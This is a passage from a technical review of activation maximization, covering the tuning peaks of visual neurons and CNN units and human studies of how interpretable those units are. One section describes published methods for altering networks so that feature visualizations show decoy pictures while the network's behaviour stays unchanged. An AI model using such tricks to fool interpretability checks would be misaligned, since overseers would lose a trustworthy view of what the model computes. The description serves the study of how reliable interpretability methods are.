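where θ is the angle from the peak, κ is the sharpness of the hill, and A and b set its height and baseline. Additional terms allow the hill to be elongated. The fits accounted for a median of 72% of the variation between images, while noise would have limited even a perfect description to about 88%. Most of the well-fitted maps had a single, fairly round peak.

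As with the level-set maps, other peaks could lie outside the half-sphere. The fitted function also can't have more than two peaks, since its exponent is a quadratic function on a sphere. Most electrodes recorded several neurons at once, so a site could have two peaks even if each neuron had only one.

### Differences from early to late areas

Peaks were sharper in later areas, and searches there took longer. Wang and Ponce also ran searches that could use only 50 randomly chosen dimensions of the generator's 4,096-dimensional input space:

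| Area | Sharpness κ | Angle at which a round hill falls to half its height | Generations to reach 63% of the highest response | Response gain with 50 dimensions, relative to the full search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1/V2 | 0.72 | 88° | 12 | 101% |
| V4 | 1.82 | 52° | 21 | 84% |
| IT | 3.19 | 38° | 29 | 71% |

The angles are calculated from the average sharpness. An earlier study, *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity and gaze behavior*, also found that searches took longer in IT than in V1/V2.

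The last column is surprising for V1/V2. Searches within random 50-dimensional slices worked as well as unrestricted ones, even though such a slice typically gets no closer than about 84 degrees to any particular input, or about 72 degrees counting only the roughly 500 dimensions that noticeably change the image. Images that strongly excite these sites must therefore be widespread.

This could mean that the sites have many separate peaks, but one peak with many flat directions would have the same effect. Wang and Ponce reproduced the trends with a simulated neuron whose response is approximately

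r(z) = exp(−Σ (zᵢ − cᵢ)² / 2σ²)

where z is the generator's input, c is the best input, σ is the width of the peak, and the sum covers only D of the 4,096 dimensions. The other dimensions have almost no effect. When D was 10, restricting the search made no difference, but when D was large, it did. Wang therefore infers that neurons in later areas are probably sensitive to more dimensions. The simulated neuron has only one peak by construction, so it shows that one peak is enough to explain the trends, not that real neurons have only one.

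The increase in sharpness also appeared in VGG-16 and six other image classifiers. This part of the comparison between brains and artificial networks seems sound, although it relies on the same generator for both.

### One neuron, two generators

The choice of generator can determine which image looks like a neuron's favorite. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds across the visual hierarchy*, ran two searches for the same site at once, alternating between their images. One search used DeePSim, which mostly produces textures without clear objects, and the other used BigGAN, which produces realistic objects. The searches significantly raised the firing rate in the following numbers of sessions:

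| Area | Texture generator | Object generator |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| IT | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

When both searches succeeded in IT, the final responses were nearly equal. For one IT site, the texture generator produced a brown curved surface and the object generator produced a bird-like creature on grass. Both images contained a similar curved edge, which formed the bird's neck in the second.

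Wang and Ponce conclude that many neurons respond to local features like this edge, rather than to whole objects or to several unrelated things. Their measurements support this, but the effects are small. They mapped which parts of each image best predicted the firing. The maps for two images had a median correlation of 0.13 when the images came from the same site and about zero when they came from different sites. The overall similarity of the images, measured with a robust ResNet-50, was 0.414 for the same site and 0.397 for different sites.

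The curved surface and the bird could be separate peaks or lie on one ridge, and only responses to images along a path between them could show which. Wang and Ponce would have missed one of the two images if they had used just one of the generators.

A neuron's best image can also depend on the time window in which its spikes are counted. In IT, the evolved textures produced more firing from 50 to 90 milliseconds after the image appeared, while the evolved objects produced more from 110 milliseconds on. A unit in an ordinary image classifier has only one activation per image, so this problem doesn't arise there.

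### Why a ramp has no peak of its own

Wang and Ponce also tested what happens when a search stops short of a peak. In 55 experiments with BigGAN, they moved away from the final image along 10 to 20 perpendicular directions and recorded responses to nine images on each line. They called a curve bell-shaped if it had one peak inside the measured range, and a ramp if it rose or fell all the way across. Among the lines with significant changes in firing, the results were:

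| Preceding search | Bell-shaped | Ramp | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised the response strongly | 52% | 12% | 36% |
| Did not | 25% | 36% | 39% |

The highest point on a ramp is where the measurement stopped, so the response may peak outside the measured range. A linear unit can produce either a ramp or a bell-shaped curve, depending on the range measured. For inputs of fixed norm, its response is proportional to cos θ, where θ is the angle between the input and the unit's weight vector, so its only peak is at θ = 0. Measuring up to 40 degrees either side of that peak gives a bell-shaped curve, and measuring from 50 to 130 degrees gives a ramp.

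This may explain why some earlier studies of face neurons reported ramps while others found bell-shaped tuning. However, a response that is bell-shaped along one line could still rise in another direction, so the curve doesn't prove there is a peak. BigGAN's input has 256 dimensions, and each experiment tested at most 20.

### Preferred and anti-preferred images

Some images reduce a neuron's firing below its resting level. Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Tails*, call them anti-preferred images and argue that they are as important to V4 neurons as preferred ones. To look for them, they measured how lopsided each neuron's responses to natural images were, using

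skewness = average of ((r − m)/s)³

where r is the response to one image, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of all responses. Skewness is large when a few images produce very strong responses and most produce almost none. It is near zero when unusually weak responses are about as common and extreme as unusually strong ones. The medians were:

| Neurons or units | Median skewness |
|---|---|
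| V1 neurons | 1.17 |
| V4 neurons | 0.87 |
| IT neurons | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50, early layer | 0.99 |
| ResNet-50, middle layer | 2.06 |
| ResNet-50, late layer | 4.43 |

Units in the deeper layers thus have much more skewed responses than neurons. But Gondur and colleagues measured the units after the ReLU, which could account for much of the difference. If a unit's weighted sums follow a bell curve centered on zero, the ReLU alone raises the skewness from 0 to 1.64. If the center is one standard deviation below zero, the skewness rises to about 4.1.

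Skewness also doesn't measure the number of peaks. Among inputs with the same norm, the response u has one peak, u² has two, and u² + v² has a ring of peaks. If u and v vary independently across natural images and follow bell curves centered on zero, these responses have skewness 0, 2.83 and 2, respectively.

A peak can leave out half of a neuron's tuning because it may contain no trace of what suppresses the neuron. Take two perpendicular patterns p and q, and suppose that the response is

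f(x) = ReLU(u) − ReLU(v)

where u and v are the image's components along p and q. Among images of norm 1, the response is highest at p and lowest at q. Another neuron could have the same peak at p but a different suppressing pattern, and activation maximization would give the same picture for both. This fits Gondur and colleagues' suggestion that V4 neurons may combine excitatory and inhibitory inputs. A linear unit is different, because its lowest response is always at the photographic negative of its peak.

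To test their idea in an animal, Gondur and colleagues fitted networks to the V4 recordings and used them to choose images from a set of 500,000. They showed the chosen images to the monkey. The typical preferred image produced a response at about the 98th percentile of responses to random images, and the typical anti-preferred image at about the 5th. Anti-preferred images reduced firing below the level for a blank gray screen, so they weren't simply images without features. Neurons with similar preferred images usually had different anti-preferred ones.

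They also compared ways of choosing images to train a new network to predict a neuron's responses. With fewer than 5,000 images, a mix of preferred and anti-preferred images worked better than random ones, but preferred images alone worked worse. For ResNet-50 units after the ReLU, preferred images alone worked better than random ones, and adding anti-preferred images still helped. If a unit detects dogs, pictures of dogs alone don't show which other objects it ignores.

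People benefited from seeing both preferred and anti-preferred examples too. Participants saw two images and guessed which would produce the larger response, with feedback after each guess. The responses came from ten fitted V4 neurons or ten ResNet-50 units, because real V4 responses were too noisy for people to predict. For the fitted neurons, average accuracy was 80.5%. Participants did best if they had first seen both kinds of example, while seeing only one kind was about as useful as seeing none. For the ResNet-50 units, preferred examples alone were as good as both.

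Some V4 neurons lack such a clear lower end. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* compares images with each neuron's most and least activating images. Both similarities help predict the responses of some neurons, but similarity to the most activating image matters more for neurons that fire strongly to only a few images.

### Sets of different but equally exciting images

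A fitted network can also reveal different images that excite the same neuron, much as diverse feature visualization does for artificial units. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) recorded from thousands of neurons in mouse V1 while showing 5,100 natural images. They fitted networks to the responses and, for each neuron, generated 20 images that differed as much as possible in their pixels but still produced at least 85% of the highest response in the model. The next day, they showed these images to the same mice. Across 500 neurons, the images produced an average of 75% of the response to the single best image.

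Even a neuron with a simple peak can respond at 85% of its maximum to somewhat varied inputs. As a check, Ding and colleagues applied their method to simulated simple cells, which respond to stripes in one exact position, and to simulated complex cells. Real neurons ranged continuously in variety between these two simulated types.

Another control gives stronger evidence of elongated peaks. The researchers changed the best image in random directions, keeping the results closer to it than any of the 20 varied images. These closer images excited the neuron only 55% as much as the varied images did, whereas on a round peak they should have excited it more. The response must therefore stay high along particular directions, as on a ridge.

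For many neurons, one part of the image had to contain a fixed pattern, while another could contain any crop of a certain texture. Neither type of simulated cell has this kind of invariance. Images that Ding and colleagues built this way produced 86% as much response as the 20 varied images, while images made entirely of texture crops produced only 31%. As with the texture units in VGG-19, this suggests a path of small shifts between different images, though an average can't prove it.

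Baroni, Bashiri and colleagues developed a method that learns a continuous set of images along which a neuron's response stays nearly constant, and tested it on simulated neurons and on a network fitted to macaque V1 (*Learning invariance manifolds of visual sensory neurons*). Bashiri, Baroni and colleagues point out that a finite collection of images gives only isolated samples of such a set (*Learning and aligning single-neuron invariance manifolds in visual cortex*). A continuous set shows how those samples connect, but a method that learns only one set may miss a separate peak.

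### Limits of experiments on real neurons

Repeating the 2009 experiment on a real neuron, with nine random starts at 30 minutes per search, would take four and a half hours. The 29 starts needed to be fairly sure of finding a peak that attracts 10% of starts would take more than 14 hours. Researchers could spread the searches over several days, but Wang and Ponce can't be certain that an electrode picks up the same neurons each time. By contrast, they ran 792,000 searches in a trained network.

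Noise makes shallow dips especially hard to measure. Suppose a neuron fires at 100 spikes per second, which gives about 15 spikes in the 150-millisecond window. If the variance of the count equals its mean, a common rough assumption, the count typically varies by about four spikes from one presentation to the next. An experimenter would have to show each of the two images about 50 times for a 10% dip to be twice its standard error, but an evolution experiment shows each image only once. An artificial unit with fixed weights gives the same activation every time it receives the same image, apart from rounding errors.

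Fitting a network first avoids most of these limits, since researchers can search it as often as they like. In *Deep learning-driven characterization of single cell tuning in primate visual area V4*, Willeke, Restivo and colleagues (2026) fitted a network to 1,224 neurons, using 9,000 to 12,075 images per session, and generated a most exciting image for individual neurons. But this kind of search finds the fitted network's peaks, and the network may have extra peaks or lack some of the neuron's. Researchers can detect a false peak by showing the network's best images to the animal, but they can't find a peak this way if the network never learned it.

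## What one preferred image tells about a unit

Erhan and colleagues wrote that displaying a unit's dominant pattern "provides a good characterization of what the unit does". This is a much stronger claim than that the response has one peak. Five premises connect the two:

1. The search finds the highest peak.
2. No other peak is comparable in height.
3. The response falls steadily as an image becomes less like the one at the peak.
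4. The natural images that activate the unit lie on the slopes of this peak.
5. A person can tell what the pattern shows.

### How each premise can fail

Each premise can fail while the other four hold. In the invented examples below, p and q are perpendicular patterns, and u and v are an image's components along p and q. All patterns and images have norm 1.

A search can miss the highest peak even when no other peak is nearly as high. For example, the response u² + u has a peak of 2 at p and a peak of 0 at −p. If p is mostly dark, practically every search from starts like those of 2009 ends at −p. A cosine of −0.7 between p and plain gray is enough for this to happen.

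Suppose a unit has two rival peaks, with response max(u, 0.98v), where u peaks at a pattern p that looks like a clock and v peaks at a pattern q that looks like static. About half of all searches end at each pattern, and keeping the result with the strongest response gives the clock. The static excites the unit almost as strongly, but if no photograph contains that pattern, the clock is still a good guide to which photographs excite the unit.

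The response u − 10v² has only one peak, at p, but it falls much faster in some directions than in others. An image 18 degrees from p gives a response of about zero if the rest of it is q, while an image 60 degrees from p gives 0.5 if it contains no q. Someone who compared both with the preferred image would probably expect the first to give the stronger response, because the preferred image contains no q and so doesn't show that q lowers the response.

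Photographs may also lie on a different peak from the preferred image. If a unit's response is max(u, 0.2v), the peak at p is five times as high as the one at q, so the best of several searches will almost certainly find p. If photographs contain q but never p, then p doesn't explain the unit's response to any of them.

Finally, a linear unit may have weights that look like static. Such a unit has one peak and its response falls off evenly from there, but people can't make sense of its preferred image.

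A single peak is therefore neither sufficient nor always necessary for a unit to be easy to interpret. The unit that responds to both static and clocks is one example of why it isn't always necessary. Another example is a unit that pools over a 2-by-2 block. Its four equally high peaks differ only by a one-pixel shift, so any one of them describes the unit well.

### Average, keep the highest or show all

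Of the three options that Erhan and colleagues gave for a unit with several peaks, averaging the results is the riskiest. The response u² has equally high peaks at p and −p, and their average is

(p + (−p)) / 2 = 0

which is a blank image with a response of zero. If five of nine searches end at p and four at −p, the average is p/9, a faint copy of p that hides the other peak. Averaging images spread evenly around a ring also gives a blank.

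Averaging perpendicular patterns can be just as misleading, even though they don't cancel. For the response max(u, v), the average of p and q, rescaled to norm 1, gives 0.71, which is the lowest response on the best path between the two peaks. Averaging works well when the results are nearly identical, but then there is little need for it.

Erhan and colleagues kept the highest result. This gives an image that the unit responds to strongly, but the choice of image may depend on a trivial difference, as in the ring example when b is close to 1.

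Bladon and Bent instead recommend looking at all the results and choosing a representative image. But this favors images that match what the researcher expects to see, so a face-like result is less persuasive if someone picked it for looking like a face.

Showing all the results avoids both problems but can produce a long list of near-duplicates. It is more useful to group results when the unit's response barely drops between them, then show one or two images from each group with their activations.

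### Can people predict what a unit will do?

A good explanation should help people predict a unit's response to images they haven't seen. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines the usefulness of an explanation as

P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) reported the first such test of hidden layers in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They studied channels of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, averaging each channel's activation over all positions. Participants saw two photographs, one that activated the channel very strongly and one that activated it very weakly, and had to pick the strongly activating one. As references, they also saw nine other images with very high activations and nine with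 very low ones. These were either photographs or synthetic images made by activation maximization.

Ten people took part in the first experiment. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs. Without any reference images, they did little better than chance (50%). They also gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic images.

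A second experiment, with 23 people, included a condition in which participants saw only one strongly activating image. Their accuracy was about 65% with a synthetic image and 73% with a photograph. With nine images, it rose to 72% for synthetic images and 91% for photographs. People who knew about convolutional networks did no better than people who didn't, and carefully selected channels were not significantly easier than random ones.

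Borowski and colleagues used photographs as test images, which may give photographs an unfair advantage over synthetic images. They argue that people mostly want to know how a network treats natural images. This is reasonable, but the test doesn't measure how well synthetic images describe the rest of image space.

Supporters of synthetic images often argue that they isolate the feature that causes the activation. A photograph of a dog's eye usually includes the rest of the face, so it is hard to know which part matters. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this with 323 online participants and two of the researchers themselves. Participants saw two copies of a strongly activating photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and had to choose the copy that still activated the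 unit more. The results were:

| Help given | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 68% |
| Photographs, a mixture of both, or partly blurred photographs | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

Synthetic images improved accuracy by about 8 percentage points, not significantly more than the 6 or 7 points from the alternatives. Choosing the copy in which the main object was more visible gave 63% accuracy. The test is quite hard, though, because a square of fixed size may cover only part of the relevant feature. The two researchers did only 1 to 6 points better than the other participants.

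### Weaker responses are harder to predict

The task is easiest with photographs that produce extreme activations. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) also used less extreme ones and tested 767 units in nine networks with more than 1,900 participants. In the easy version, participants were right about 80% of the time with photographs as references. Synthetic images were less helpful in every network tested with both. Larger networks and larger training sets made no practical difference.

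For two networks, they then chose test photographs from around the 99th percentile of activations instead of the very top. Accuracy with synthetic images fell almost to chance. Accuracy with photographs also dropped sharply, and fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. People apparently learn little from an image near the peak about responses that are weaker but still unusually strong, which is a problem for the premise that the response falls off in a way people can judge.

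Another possible explanation is that the moderately activating photographs belong to a different peak. Zimmermann and colleagues consider this unlikely because the distribution of activations across photographs has one hump and a smooth tail. But one hump in this distribution doesn't imply one peak in image space. If u follows a bell curve centered on zero across photographs, u² has a single hump near zero, although the response has separate peaks at p and −p. So the most activating photographs and those at the 95th percentile could still lie on different peaks.

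The easy task may also overstate how well people understand units. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced the strongly activating reference photographs with ones from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about what a unit prefers. Participants did better than chance anyway, choosing correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. They could still rule out the photograph that resembled the weakly activating references. People in the earlier single-image test couldn't do this because they saw no such references.

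Colin and colleagues designed two new tasks, in which participants either clicked where they expected a feature to be active in a new photograph or described the feature in their own words. The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on six vision transformers, and the analysis covered 377 participants. The typical score for clicking, where chance is 50, ranged from 71 for DINOv2 to 86 for a similarly sized transformer trained with labels.

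People were most confident when describing DINOv2's features, but their descriptions of those features agreed with each other least. So the fact that a picture seems clear to one person is weak evidence that it identifies the feature. Everyone saw a synthetic image, nine photographs and maps of the active areas together, so the study doesn't measure how much the synthetic image helped.

Better search methods can make synthetic images easier to understand. *VITAL* (2025) presents one such method, and its images did best when 58 people rated and described images from several methods. But an image prior can add structure that isn't needed to excite the unit. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* warns that hand-designed restrictions may introduce such biases. Before concluding that a more natural-looking image explains the unit better, one should therefore check that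 it also leads to better predictions.

### Changing the picture without changing the network's behavior

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, altered networks so that activation maximization gave misleading pictures while the networks classified photographs almost exactly as before. Their first method uses a small circuit that tells photographs apart from the images that appear during a search. In simplified form, the altered unit computes

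A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

where F is the original response, D is a decoy response, and k is a very large number. E is 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image from a search. For a photograph, the large k switches off the first term and A equals F. During a search, the second term is off and A equals D, so the search finds the decoy's preferred image.

The researchers could make a unit's picture show the *Mona Lisa*. They also gave every output unit of GoogLeNet another output unit's picture. The detector distinguished the two kinds of image with 99.5% accuracy, and the network's classification accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

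The second method, which needs no detector, adds a term that is zero for every photograph but becomes large at the much higher activations reached in a search for a unit's preferred image. With this term added to one layer of ResNet-50, the searches produced nearly the same picture for all 512 units, and classification accuracy didn't change.

Both methods change the response in a part of image space that contains no photographs. Nine random starts could all lead to the resulting peak, and that peak could be far higher than any other, without explaining anything about how the unit responds to photographs. The invented response max(u, 0.2v) has the same problem.

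Ordinary networks don't contain such deliberate tricks, but searches for their units' preferred images also go well beyond photographs. In Bladon and Bent's study, the face region's predicted response to its synthetic image was about four times its predicted response to a photograph of a face. This comparison used just one photograph, but it suggests that natural images can produce responses far below the maximum.

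Geirhos and colleagues tested whether an unaltered GoogLeNet processes synthetic images differently from photographs. In each layer, they measured how similarly the synthetic image for a class and photographs of that class activated the units. They scaled the results so that 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The synthetic images scored about 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, and the similarity increased only in the last third.

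They conclude that synthetic images largely take different paths through the network than natural images do. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't trace those paths. A synthetic image may contain the right shapes in unnatural colors or in many copies, which would also make the early activations differ. The result is still a good reason not to assume that natural images lie on the slopes of the peak.

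Geirhos and colleagues also found that 2.3% to 4.4% of the units in three ResNets, counting each position in a channel separately, were not activated by any photograph in the ImageNet training set. Some whole channels were never activated either, yet their preferred images looked no different from those of active channels. So even a clear preferred image doesn't show that the network uses the unit for anything.

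### What a peak can and can't pin down

Suppose someone knows which images produce a unit's highest and lowest responses, knows both values, and has to predict the response to a new image. Guessing the midpoint is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that for neural networks in general, no rule can guarantee a smaller error, or even guarantee a correct answer to whether the new response is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

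Monotonic functions are also unimodal. If brightening a pixel never lowers the response, then neither does brightening a whole image until it is completely white, so the images with the highest response form one connected set. Knowing this still doesn't allow reliable predictions of the unit's response to other images.

Surprisingly, the result also holds for linear functions with more than one input. Take an image with two pixels between 0 and 1, and compare these units:

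f = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂

g = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂

The functions f and g both have a maximum of 1 when all the pixels are white and a minimum of 0 when all the pixels are black. But if only the first pixel is white, f is 0.9 and g is 0.1.

This case depends on limiting the pixel values. If the norm is fixed instead, a linear unit's preferred image is its pattern of weights. The highest and lowest responses then give the size of the weights and the constant, so someone who knows that the unit is linear can predict its response to every image. Fixing the norm doesn't solve the problem for nonlinear units. If u ranges from −1 to 1, two units with responses u and u³ have the same highest and lowest responses, to the same images, but at u = 0.5 one responds with 0.5 and the other with 0.125.

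The proofs rule out only a guarantee that covers every function of a given kind and every possible image. A preferred image can still be useful for a particular trained unit and typical photographs, as people's 82% accuracy in the easy task shows. It helps when the unit has additional regularities, such as being nearly linear.

Geirhos and colleagues found preliminary evidence for this. They started searches from strongly activating photographs and measured how much the gradient changed direction. Units whose gradient turned less in the first steps were somewhat easier for people to interpret (the rank correlation was −0.36). Over all 512 steps, the correlation was only −0.13, which wasn't significant.

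### Are single units special?

Even a perfectly described unit may be the wrong thing to describe. In 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues argued in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that single units are no more meaningful than random combinations of them. If φ(x) is the list of activations that image x produces in a layer, a combination has the response

w·φ(x)

where w is a list of random weights. A single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. For one random combination in a digit network, the top images shared a loop at the lower left, which seems as coherent as the diagonal stroke that one unit's images shared. AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, gave similar results.

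A single peak doesn't answer this objection, because it would not distinguish a linear unit from a random linear combination of units in the same layer. Any such combination is itself linear, so it also has exactly one peak when the input's norm is fixed.

The evidence for the objection is limited, though, because Szegedy and colleagues judged the images by eye, and people can easily find something in common among a few similar digits. In a stronger test, people would predict the responses of units and of random combinations of units, using the same kind of reference images for both.

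Later work gives a reason to expect single units to be special. The activation function acts on each unit separately, so the layer doesn't treat all directions alike. Suppose two units receive the sums 1 and −1. ReLU turns them into 1 and 0. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees first gives 1.41 and 0, which ReLU leaves unchanged, so rotating back gives 1 and −1 rather than 1 and 0. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) attributes the special status of single units entirely to this kind of design choice. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) suggests that units that are often active while others are silent become the most interpretable.

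Comparisons between networks also provide evidence. If units are special, separately trained networks should develop similar ones, and randomly rotating one network's activations should make the match worse. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) describes a test of this kind. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026), citing work by Khosla and colleagues, reports that the units of convolutional networks are close to the best possible alignment, and much closer than the individual dimensions it studied in language models.

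This makes the 2013 conclusion look too strong for vision networks. But the 2026 paper also points out that a special direction can represent more than one feature. Single units may be a sensible place to start and still be polysemantic or have several peaks.

### What to report about one unit

Someone who wants to explain a unit with a picture should also report:

- **The target and the limits on the image.** The target could be one position or a whole channel, and the limit could be a fixed norm, a range of pixel values or an image generator.
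- **The starts.** This includes how many there were, how the researcher drew them and whether some were photographs.
- **A numerical measure of agreement.** This could be the share of results within a stated angle or perceptual distance of the best one, with repeated searches from a single start for comparison.
- **The height of every distinct peak found.** Giving the activation for the best photograph as well shows how far the search went beyond natural images.
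- **The dips between peaks.** These are the lowest responses on the best paths found, not just on straight blends, and with free pixels as well if the search used a generator.
- **Diverse images that still activate the unit strongly.** The report should state the minimum activation, such as 90% of the maximum, and compare the variety with that for a linear unit.
- **Photographs from the whole range of activations.** Those near the middle and at the bottom show what the unit ignores and what suppresses it. If possible, people should also try to predict the responses to new photographs from the same range, with and without the preferred image.
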